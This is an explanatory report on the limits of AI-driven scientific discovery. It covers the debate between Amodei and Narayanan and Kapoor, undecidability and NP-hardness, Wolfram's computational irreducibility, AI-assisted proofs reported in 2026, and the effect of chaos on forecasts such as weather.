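# Limits of AI-driven scientific discovery: practical gains and fundamental ceilings

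## The question and the two positions

AI-driven scientific discovery is the use of artificial intelligence to find new results in mathematics and the natural sciences. In the 1970s and 1980s, a program called BACON searched numerical data for simple laws relating two variables, as Jedlička recounts in *Quo Vadis?* (2026). More recently, AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino-acid sequence, earned its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

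In 2026 general-purpose AI models solved or helped solve famous open problems in mathematics. In early September an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, in 88 hours. Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* reports that on October 6 OpenAI released 719 papers with the same model's solutions to at least 372 other open problems. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

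Laboratory and clinical results have come more slowly, and people interpret the difference in two ways. On the gains-first view, AI will make large practical contributions long before any fundamental limit matters. On the limits-early view, limits of some kind will restrict its contributions early. Both views concern substantial contributions, meaning new results that specialists count as advances, not help with routine work such as tidying code or summarising papers.

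### Does a ceiling exist, how high is it, and does it matter?

Discussions of "the limits of AI in science" usually conflate three questions: whether a ceiling exists, how far above present science it is, and whether it prevents the results people want.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI-driven scientific discovery has a ceiling. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is about as hopeful as anyone in the debate, yet his *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) treats physical laws such as the speed of light as absolute. In the Wolfram Institute's *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software maker Stephen Wolfram asks whether AI can answer every scientific question and replies "inevitably and firmly no", though he grants that AI can help science. He and Amodei disagree about what follows from the existence of a ceiling.

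A ceiling's practical importance is also separate from its distance above present science. Three bodies pulling on one another by gravity generally move chaotically, so small errors in their measured starting positions grow fast. Amodei concedes that even a very powerful AI could predict such a system only marginally further ahead than today's computers can. That ceiling is just above present science, but it doesn't block anything a cancer patient needs. The speed of light is a remote ceiling, since the fastest spacecraft have stayed below a thousandth of it, but it would stop anyone who wanted to make a round trip to the nearest star in under eight years.

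### Kinds of limit

A *limit in principle* is a bound that no reasoner can pass, however intelligent it is. For example, erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A *practical limit* comes from present cost, data, equipment, time or institutions, and it can change. Amodei's example is particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. More intelligence would not directly help them much, but a bigger accelerator would.

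A *bottleneck* is a step that limits the speed of a whole research process when the other steps get faster. Clinical trials are the standard example. If AI cuts the time to design a drug from three years to a week, the drug still needs years of testing in patients. A step can be a bottleneck whatever kind of limit causes the delay. In a trial, some of the delay is paperwork, which a legislature could shorten, and some is the time a human body takes to respond, which may have a minimum.

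### Grades of contribution

How impressive AI's record looks depends on the kind of discovery. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into three rough grades. A *new solution or capability*, such as the transistor, works within accepted theory. A *new law* states a regularity that nobody had written down before. Kepler's laws, for example, described the orbits of the planets accurately without explaining them. A *new conceptual framework*, such as calculus or general relativity, supplies the principle or the mathematical language from which laws follow.

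James Clerk Maxwell's work shows how a framework can lead to discoveries that accurate predictions alone might miss. Mid-nineteenth-century physicists had separate laws for electricity and magnetism, and Maxwell replaced them with a few equations. The equations also implied waves that nobody had detected, and those waves became the basis of radio. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* points out that a system trained on the electromagnetic measurements of the day might have predicted them perfectly and never found radio.

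The grades describe the kind of novelty, not its importance. Schwarzschild's solution of Einstein's equations counts only as a solution, although it revealed black holes. The grades matter for this debate because Shalyt and colleagues can list AI discoveries of solutions and of laws, but put a question mark under frameworks. They think AI lacks the judgement to tell which odd idea will be worth years of effort, rather than creativity, since "novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space." Physicists rarely put that judgement into writing, so models have little chance to learn it from text.

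### Verification, and why a proof is cheaper to check than a drug

Someone also has to establish that a proposed result is correct. This work is called verification, and its cost varies enormously between fields.

Checking a mathematical proof can take very little effort with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A mathematician or a model writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. A small program at Lean's core accepts the code only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, no matter who wrote the proof or how ugly it is. According to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis first ran to 17 million lines, more than any human referee could read. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people online still confirmed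 it quickly, and that others soon cut it to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000.

People must still check that the theorem in the Lean code is the one they meant. Because Lean works from fixed axioms, Shalyt and colleagues observe, it cannot detect when those axioms need replacing, as a new framework often requires. Readers may also learn little from a checked proof. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, said of the Riemann proof, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did."

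Researchers have no comparable check to run on a drug. They have to give it to some patients and not others, then wait. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of trials to the drugs themselves, because most barely work and a small benefit is hard to distinguish from chance. A sample-size calculation supports this. In a trial with two equal groups, a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs roughly 16/d² patients, where d is the average benefit divided by the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. A strong effect (d = 0.8) therefore requires about 25 patients per group, while a weak one (d = 0.1) requires about 1,600.

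A more effective drug is also easier to verify. Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months. But even when a drug has a large effect, researchers must still wait for outcomes that take years to appear, and a treatment against ageing would have many of those.

### The case for gains first

Amodei's argument assumes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, and directs laboratory work through robots or human assistants. He then asks what such a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would do for biology, or what the "marginal returns to intelligence" would be.

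He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a technique for measuring cells or intervening in them, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to him that skill matters more than lengthy search. Many of the discoveries also came late. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. He thinks most of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams could work on them in parallel. If a lack of talent is holding the field back, supplying more could raise the rate of discovery tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is very sceptical of fitting a hundred years into one, because experiments take time and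 some have to wait for the results of others.

The CRISPR example looks stronger in hindsight than it should. Nobody knows how many other oddities in bacteria were reported in 1980s journals and led nowhere, so the 25-year delay may reflect how hard it was to pick the right one. A more intelligent reader might have picked it sooner, or might have needed the same experiments. Scientists who make several discoveries may also owe some of their later success to the money and equipment that the first one brought, though Amodei can reply that many of these projects began as scrappy afterthoughts.

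Noah Smith, an economics writer, updated the case in October 2026 in his newsletter, Noahpinion. Several economists had argued that ideas were getting harder to find. Smith replies that the supply of researchers used to depend on the number of talented people, and that recruiting more researchers diluted the talent. He cites an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that this dilution lowered average researcher ability in the United States by 37% to 53%. He argues that AI agents, meaning models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as code or search, remove this limit because adding chips now adds researchers. They also don't need the decades of training that a human scientist does, and they can combine methods from fields that no single person has mastered.

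Smith adds that AI will more or less eliminate the theory bottleneck. His own examples suggest that this gain is smaller than it sounds. Watson and Crick, for instance, needed only about a year to work out the shape of DNA once the data existed. He concedes that returns may eventually diminish and that humans may still have to supply some long-term conceptual thinking, but he expects the next few decades to be an amazing time for science.

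Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI have made forecasts similar to Amodei's, and MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) cites all three. Each of them runs an organisation that builds AI, so their arguments are better evidence than their confidence.

### The case for early limits

Wolfram's version concerns limits in principle. Some systems follow simple, fully known rules, yet the only way to learn what they will do is to work through every step. He calls this computational irreducibility, and it limits AI just as it limits humans. He concludes that science will never be finished.

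But Wolfram also holds that every computationally irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" where shortcuts exist, and that AI may be good at finding them. These claims don't establish when AI-driven discovery will reach its limits. Irreducibility implies early limits only if the results people want lie mostly outside the pockets. Wolfram supports that premise only with the general point that nature often determines which problems scientists must solve.

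The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor approach the same question through policy, and base their argument on practical limits. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that going beyond existing knowledge will probably require experiments on people or organisations, from drug tests to economic policy, and that societies will not let anyone scale up such experiments quickly. They call the resulting limits "hard", but in this report's terms the limits are practical, because a society could decide to permit more experiments.

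Narayanan and Kapoor compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars, both of which learned by trial and correction. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because a mistake on the road can kill someone. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many limits on AI lie outside the AI systems, so a system cannot escape them by improving its own design. Progress in AI capabilities since then has not refuted this point.

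Their position is less sceptical than its reputation suggests. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology. They think work should begin with the clinical-trial bottleneck, by asking whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could change their procedures. Amodei also wants trials reformed. He and they still disagree mostly about how fast institutions will move.

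In *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that human scientists keep forming hunches as they watch their experiments, whereas a model largely stops learning this way once its training ends. This is a practical limit that a different design might remove.

### Different fields, different answers

One can take different positions on different fields of science. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, a 2026 column in The Korea Times, proposes that intelligence is worth most where feedback is fast and clear. It includes mathematics, programming and weather forecasting in this group, but not curing cancer, because living systems take years to respond. Its historical example is the Manhattan Project, which spent 4% of its budget on Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, and 80% on the plants that made uranium and plutonium. Cost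 shares are a rough guide to what held the project back, but they show that much of it was industrial production rather than thinking.

By that rule, the gains-first view already describes much of mathematics, while the limits-early view may describe medicine for years to come. Both views can also apply within a single field. According to Mint, mathematicians who object to OpenAI's October papers say that hundreds of solutions have brought them no surprising ideas. If they are right, solutions have become plentiful in mathematics, but new frameworks are still as rare as before.

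### What would count as evidence

The most useful evidence for deciding between the two positions would come from slow fields. Both sides already accept that conjectures get solved and impossibility theorems get proved, so one more of either would change little. A treatment that originated with an AI and worked well enough to get through trials in about a year would support the gains-first view, as would several new tools of CRISPR's importance in a single year, compared with the roughly one a year that Amodei counts now. The early-limits view would gain support if AI multiplied the number of drug candidates but the number of drugs that pass their trials stayed flat for a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because most of the remaining error is due to chance. A clear and lasting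 lead for AI in such forecasting would count against them.

The lack of an AI-made cure in 2026 is not evidence for either position. Amodei's forecast of 5 to 10 years starts only when an AI that fits his description exists, and in February 2026 he gave a 90% chance of that happening within ten years, according to cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*. Today's models prove unsolved theorems, as his description requires. But when Narayanan and Kapoor's group gave agents two open-ended research questions, expert reviewers rejected both of the resulting papers, according to the group's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology.

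A failure to find new frameworks would be harder to interpret, since the cause could lie in the AI or in physics. To tell which, Shalyt and colleagues suggest training a model only on material from 1911 or earlier, before general relativity, to see whether it arrives at principles like Einstein's, or placing it in artificial worlds with hidden laws. If a model passed such tests but still found no comparable principles in the real world, the remaining theories might be too complex to find or beyond the reach of experiment. If it also failed the tests, the AI would be the first place to look for the cause.

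## Limits from the theory of computation

Computer science supplies the firmest limits in principle, because some of them are theorems, which no later discovery can overturn. But the results people cite against AI also include unproved conjectures and a philosophical thesis. Most of these results concern methods that must work on every possible case, and science seldom needs such methods.

### Undecidable problems

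A problem is *undecidable* if no program can answer every instance of it correctly. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop, is undecidable. Suppose a program H always answered correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops for ever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops if H predicts that D will loop. H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist. The proof assumes nothing about how H works, so it covers any AI that runs on a computer.

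The theorem doesn't settle whether a particular program stops. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about the divisors of each whole number. A short program could therefore check each whole number in turn and stop at the first one that breaks the inequality. Nobody knew whether that program would ever stop until November 2026, when Alpöge's proof with Claude implied that it never would.

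In a similar result from physics, Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved in 2015 that no program can determine, for every idealised quantum material, whether it has a gap between its two lowest energy levels. Physicists can still study individual materials. According to a list quoted in the newsletter thezvi (2026), OpenAI's October release settled a famous example, the Haldane gap in a chain of spin-one magnetic atoms.

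### NP-hard problems

NP-hard problems do have a method that always works, but it may take too long to use. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), which *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains with on/off switches. SAT is the problem of deciding whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule in a list. With three switches and the rules "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on", five of the eight possible settings obey both rules. The obvious method is to try every setting, but 100 switches have about 10³⁰ settings.

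A proposed setting is easy to check by going through the rules. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check NP, and the class of problems that are quick to solve P. "Quick" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. A problem is *NP-hard* if a quick method for solving it would yield a quick method for every problem in NP. SAT and the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities, are both NP-hard.

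If P and NP are different classes, as most specialists believe, no fast algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem. This limit concerns the worst case, and some instances may still be easy. In an interview that Mediafax reproduced, MIT complexity theorist Ryan Williams said that people solve SAT, an NP-hard problem, "all the time in practice", for instance to verify that hardware and software designs are correct.

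### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram's computational irreducibility concerns predicting how a system will behave when its rules are already known. His favourite examples are cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. He found one called rule 30 in 1981 by having a computer run every rule of a certain simple kind. With 1 for black and 0 for white, rule 30 turns a single black cell into 111, then 11001, then 1101111, and the pattern soon looks random. The standard way to find the millionth row is to compute all the rows before it. Some other rules have an obvious shortcut. For example, if a cell turns black whenever it or a neighbour is black, the rows are 1, 111, 11111 and so on, so the millionth can be written down without computing the earlier ones.

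Wolfram's general claim rests on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that the computations in nature, brains and AI systems are at most equally sophisticated, so none of them can systematically jump ahead of the others. He calls irreducibility a sharpening of Gödel's theorem that mathematics cannot be reduced to a mechanical procedure, but unlike that theorem, his principle is a thesis about the world and has no proof. The nearest established result is the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which guarantees that some computations cannot be shortened by much but does not establish whether rule 30, or a living cell, is among them.

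The Wolfram Institute page also describes two kinds of experiment with neural networks. In the first, Wolfram trained a small network on part of a wave, like the motion of a weight on a spring, and asked it to continue the curve. The network reproduced the part it had seen but couldn't extend it. Longer training barely helped, and larger networks did better but still failed. When Wolfram changed the activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its inputs, the predicted curve changed to resemble the new function's graph. He accepts that a network trained on many waves would succeed, but he regards this as pattern matching.

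The second experiment used a cellular automaton whose behaviour was partly simple and partly complicated. Wolfram trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide, to predict the second half of each pattern from the first. Its predictions were basically right where the behaviour was simple, and often roughly right but wrong in the details where it was complicated. More training improved the predictions until they seemed to level off, though Wolfram notes that sudden improvements had occurred during training and might occur again.

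These results are consistent with irreducibility, but they are weak evidence for it. A network can fail because no shortcut exists or because training did not find one, and this network was tiny by 2026 standards. A current AI agent would instead work out the rule from the examples and write a program to run it. The program would take as many steps as the automaton, which is consistent with Wolfram's limit, but its prediction would be exact. Irreducibility limits prediction most when the system is too large to simulate or its rules are unknown.

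Wolfram's own discoveries give more reason for hope. He used systematic search to find a single axiom for logic with six operations, when the simplest known system had nine. The same method led him to a universal computer with only two states and three colours. If simple rules regularly produce behaviour that nobody could foresee, a fast computer that tries many rules will keep finding unexpected results.

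### The argument from complexity to weak AI

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, used complexity theory to argue against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI redesigns itself so fast that it becomes godlike almost at once. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes Naam and reconstructs a broader argument that AI will have only small effects. It has five premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are NP-hard or otherwise computationally hard.
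2. Such tasks can be solved only at small sizes.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

It follows that each AI will matter little. If we also assume that many small effects add up to a small total, then all AIs together will matter little too. Gwern accepts that the reasoning is valid but thinks every premise is false or doubtful.

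**Typical cases.** The first two premises rest on a confusion between a problem's hardest instances and the ones people meet. Gwern notes that researchers have found provably shortest tours through as many as 85,900 cities. SAT solvers handle planning problems with millions of rules. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, made an argument like Naam's and gave chess and Go as examples of tasks that computers had mastered. Gwern points out that both games are computationally hard in the same sense that was supposed to prevent computers from mastering such tasks.

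**Approximation.** By 2007 researchers working on the traveling salesman problem had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. A delivery company would gain almost nothing by closing that gap. Naam's own example of a hard problem is chemistry, where exact quantum calculations are infeasible for large molecules, but chemists use approximations every day.

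Approximation has limits too. The max-cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that guaranteeing more is NP-hard, and OpenAI's October release included a proof of the conjecture. This limit, too, applies to the worst networks, and a program may come much closer to the best possible number on an ordinary one.

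**Constant factors.** Complexity theory leaves out differences in computer speed and code quality. The third premise treats these differences as minor, but whether they are depends on how steeply the computation needed grows with the problem size, n. Suppose one agent has a million times the computing power of another. If the computation grows as n², the first agent can solve problems 1,000 times larger. If it grows as n⁷, as in an accurate chemistry method called coupled cluster, the first agent can solve problems about seven times larger. If it doubles with every added switch, the first agent can handle only 20 more switches.

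Naam is therefore right about problems whose typical instances take exponential time to solve. Cipher designers choose such problems so that a random key is hard to guess. Gwern's reply that greater resources can overcome steep scaling works much better for problems that take polynomial time.

An agent can sometimes avoid a hard task by changing the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can follow lines painted on the floor, and a self-driving car can measure distances with lasers instead of inferring them from camera images. A chemist who cannot calculate how strongly a molecule binds can make it and measure the binding, if the experiment is affordable.

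**Compounding.** Small advantages can become large when a task has many steps, contrary to an assumption behind the last two premises. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 500 steps without an error in fewer than 1% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed in about 61%. This calculation assumes that one error ruins the attempt, which is true of a formal proof but less so of laboratory work, where researchers often notice a mistake and repeat the step.

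Naam's calculations about self-improvement depend on a different assumption, that resources are fixed. In one version, a designer of intelligence 1 can build an AI of intelligence 2, and the difficulty of a design grows with the square of the intelligence intended. That AI can then build one of intelligence 2√2, or about 2.8. The next two generations reach 3.4 and 3.7, and the series never passes 4. But if each generation also has twice the computing power of the last, and the design budget is intelligence multiplied by computing power, the series is 1, 2, 4, 8 and does not level off. The square law is a guess in both versions. Naam acknowledged that his curves left out the benefit of new hardware over time.

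Gwern says that any one of the objections destroys the argument. This is fair, since one false premise is enough to refute the full deduction, but refuting it does not show that complexity never matters. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist whom Gwern quotes, observes that a proof that P and NP differ would limit brains as well as computers, and that machines could surpass people just by having better imperfect methods.

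### Protein folding as a test case

Naam lists some forms of protein folding among the exponentially hard problems. In a common simplified model, a protein's chain of amino acids is a string of beads on a three-dimensional grid. Some beads repel water and others attract it. The best fold is the one with the most contacts between water-repelling beads that are not already neighbours on the chain. For example, a chain of four beads with water-repelling beads at its ends has no such contacts when it is straight and one when it is bent into a U. A chain of 100 beads has more than 10⁶⁰ possible folds. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best one is NP-hard.

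AlphaFold nevertheless predicts the structures of most natural proteins well. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers every possible sequence of beads. Evolution has kept sequences that fold reliably, often within a second, because a protein that tangles is usually useless or harmful. AlphaFold also solves a different problem. It uses the sequences of related proteins and what it learned from laboratory-measured structures, rather than searching for the fold with the lowest energy.

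The case is strong evidence against inferring a practical limit from an NP-hardness proof, but weaker evidence that other scientific problems will turn out to be easy. Finding the lowest-energy state of some disordered magnets is also NP-hard, and evolution has not selected their atoms for reliable behaviour. Physicists may still not need to find that state, because a real magnet often gets stuck in a higher-energy one.

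### Conjectured limits that fell in 2026

Many textbook limits rest on conjectures. A computer scientist assumes that a well-studied problem has no method faster than those already known, then proves that a faster method for a second problem would also speed up the first. If the assumption is false, the limit on the second problem may be false too.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two of the most popular assumptions, using a proof that an Anthropic model had found. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The standard method takes about n² steps, and the new one takes about n^1.9992. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points of a network. For a network of n points, the new method reduces the number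 of steps from about n³ to about n^2.9995.

These savings matter to theory because the assumptions ruled out even the smallest improvement in the exponent, but the savings are negligible in practice. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM method saves less than 2% of the steps for a list of a billion numbers, and would halve the steps only for a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers.

Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999 for 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each rule mentions at most three switches. It says that the time needed for n switches grows at least as fast as 2^(δn), for some fixed δ above zero. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* quotes OpenAI's announcement that the hypothesis is false and that Lean has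 verified the proof. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the two companies' algorithms run in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The O hides a constant factor. √log n grows faster than log log n, so the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n and no fixed δ works. The algorithms also count the valid settings, which refutes a related hypothesis about counting. They work for rules of any fixed length, so they also refute the better-known Strong ETH, the hypothesis that no single base below 2, such as 1.999, would suffice for every rule length.

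Dias and Lima explain one of OpenAI's methods with the three switches described earlier. The two rules share switch 2, so one cannot count the settings for each rule separately and multiply. The method adds an adjustable number T and replaces switch 2 in the second rule with a mixture of (1 − T) parts switch 2 and T parts switch 3. The count becomes 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the problem splits into one part with three valid settings and another with one, giving 3 × 1 = 3. The slope there is −2, and following the line back to T = 0 gives 5, the correct count. In a large problem the line becomes a curve, and the hard part of the proof is finding a few values of T at which the problem splits with little computation. OpenAI proved its best bound by another method, in an appendix.

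The algorithm is useless in practice so far. Dias and Lima traced the hidden constants through that appendix and found that, for problems with few rules per switch, the proof guarantees that the algorithm beats trying every setting only when the total number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. No computer could store a problem that large. A program might run faster than its proof guarantees, but Impagliazzo told AFP that almost nobody would notice immediate consequences (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

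Many limits that depended on ETH survive in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues recommend replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. This hypothesis allows algorithms like the new ones, but not a running time of 2^(n^0.99) for 3-SAT. For finding a closed tour that visits every point of a planar network once, ETH had ruled out any running time whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out an exponent of n^0.49.

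The refutation also did not speed up every problem that looked similar. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that the refutation gives faster methods, in the same theoretical sense, for several standard network problems. But the paper reports no known method of this kind for related problems in which the chosen points must form a connected network. Expressing that requirement as SAT takes about n log n switches, and the extra switches cancel the gain.

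Experts had been too confident in some of these assumptions. In 2015 Piotr Indyk and Artūrs Bačkurs proved that the standard method for measuring how many edits separate two texts was essentially optimal if Strong ETH held. The Boston Globe reported in a headline that computer scientists had spent 40 years looking for a solution that "doesn't exist", although Quanta Magazine (2015) pointed out that the result depended on an unproved hypothesis. Indyk (2016) wrote in *On "the moral hazard of complexity-theoretic assumptions"* that his best guess, and that of most people he had asked, was that the hypothesis was true. The hypothesis was false, which removes this argument for the limit on comparing texts but doesn't provide a faster method.

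Williams had doubted Strong ETH for years. His attempts to refute it failed, but he says they gave him ideas that solved other problems.

### Limits that AI helped to prove

AI also made some limits firmer. The school method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) takes n³ multiplications. Decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25. For matrices with 10,000 rows, again ignoring constants, that cuts the work to about a third. According to thezvi, nobody has found a case where the new method is faster in practice.

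In November OpenAI followed with a proof that no matrix multiplication method can have an exponent below 9/4, or 2.25, as Andreas Maier described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, which would have reduced the work by a further factor of ten for matrices with 10,000 rows.

The other major lower bound that month was VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P ≠ NP. It compares the determinant and the permanent of a matrix, which for rows (a, b) and (c, d) are ad − bc and ad + bc. A computer can find the determinant of a large n × n matrix in about n³ steps, because the minus signs let it simplify the matrix first. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that any formula for the permanent needs at least on the order of n⁴/log n operations.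 The November proofs, which Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day according to Aaronson's blog, show that no fixed power of n operations is enough to compute the permanent, even for methods that reuse intermediate results.

Unlike ETH, these theorems are permanent, but they too have a defined scope. VP ≠ VNP covers only exact methods that use additions and multiplications over ordinary numbers. It does not rule out good approximations, and computer scientists already had a fast randomised one for matrices with no negative entries.

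### What an answer to P versus NP would change

Whether P equals NP was still an open question in early December 2026. A proof that they differ would change little in ordinary research, because most specialists already assume this. It would establish that no AI will ever have a quick method for every instance of SAT, but the solvers that engineers use would work as well as before.

If a proof that P equals NP came with a fast algorithm, a computer could find a Lean proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, and most of the encryption that protects the internet would fail. But the formal definition of "quick" includes a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps. For ten on-off switches, that is 10¹⁰⁰ steps, while trying every setting takes only 1,024. Even a fast algorithm would need a precisely stated problem. It could find the molecule that scores best on a formula for binding to a protein,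 but chemists would still have to test whether the formula was right.

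## Limits from chaos and missing data

Even an infinitely fast computer can only work with the measurements it has. In some systems, tiny measurement errors grow until they make forecasts useless. In other cases, nobody has made the measurements that would show which theory is right. Intelligence cannot fully make up for either problem, but scientists can often achieve their goals without solving it.

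### Chaos in a pinball machine

In a chaotic system, such as three bodies moving under gravity, small measurement errors grow exponentially. Jeffrey Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, calculated how quickly they grow in a simplified game of pinball. Three disks of radius R form a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with a gap of length L between each pair. The player tries to keep a ball bouncing among them for as long as possible.

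Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that passes a distance b from the disk's centre. It hits at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A small error db in the ball's position therefore changes the angle by dθ = db / (R cos θ). The ball reflects as light does from a mirror, so its new direction is wrong by twice that angle. After it crosses the gap to the next disk, the position error is at least

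2L dθ = 2L db / (R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R) db.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, every bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so twelve bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

Better aim helps surprisingly little. Each tenfold improvement lets a player plan log 10 / log 5, or about 1.4, more bounces. A player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre can plan about three bounces, and one who aims a million times more precisely can plan eight or nine more.

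Quantum mechanics allows finer aim than the atom's width that Heninger gives as its limit. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would allow a precision of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, enough to predict about ten more bounces. But the disks are made of atoms, so their edges are uneven at about the scale Heninger chose. Either figure puts a low ceiling on how many bounces any intelligence could predict.

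In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) extend the argument to chaotic systems in general. They point out that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable. A physicist who cannot tell where one ball will be after 20 bounces can still calculate what fraction of balls will last that long. In some systems, however, the statistics also change unpredictably. It is unclear whether the brain is one of them. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody has established whether atom-sized disturbances grow enough to change what a person does.

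### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Weather is a real chaotic system with a long record of forecasts. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual limit of about two weeks for forecasts to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. In the atmospheric model Charney's group used, small errors doubled every five days.

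In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think the limit was absolute. In pinball, each tenfold improvement in aim lets you predict the same 1.4 bounces further, however good the aim already is. In the atmosphere, smaller disturbances grow faster, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the previous one. If the first improvement added five days and each later one added half as much as the one before, no number of improvements could add more than ten days in total. Strictly, the "butterfly effect" refers to this absolute limit.

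Later simulations gave a slightly higher limit. One study that Vonich and Hakim cite found that starting data ten times more accurate than today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Others estimated the limit at 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

Machine-learning forecasts have moved closer to this horizon but have not reached it. The models learn from about 40 years of past weather how the atmosphere changes over a few hours or a day, then apply that step repeatedly to forecast further ahead. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing such forecasts in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the new forecasts have errors 5 to 15% lower than those of its physics-based model up to 15 days ahead, and their rain forecasts are equally accurate up to a day further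 ahead. They also predict the tracks of tropical cyclones better, but tend to underestimate the storms' strength.

The improvements also now take less computing power. An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes. The AI ensemble in *Sonny-ENS* (2026) beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 96% of 570 combinations of weather variable and lead time, by 8.3% on average. A smaller version, trained for the equivalent of 1.3 days on one graphics processor, still beat the physics ensemble by about 3%. AI forecasts can also improve physics models. In *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026), steering ECMWF's physics model towards an AI forecast gained up to a day and a half of lead time in the tropics and 12 to 18 hours elsewhere.

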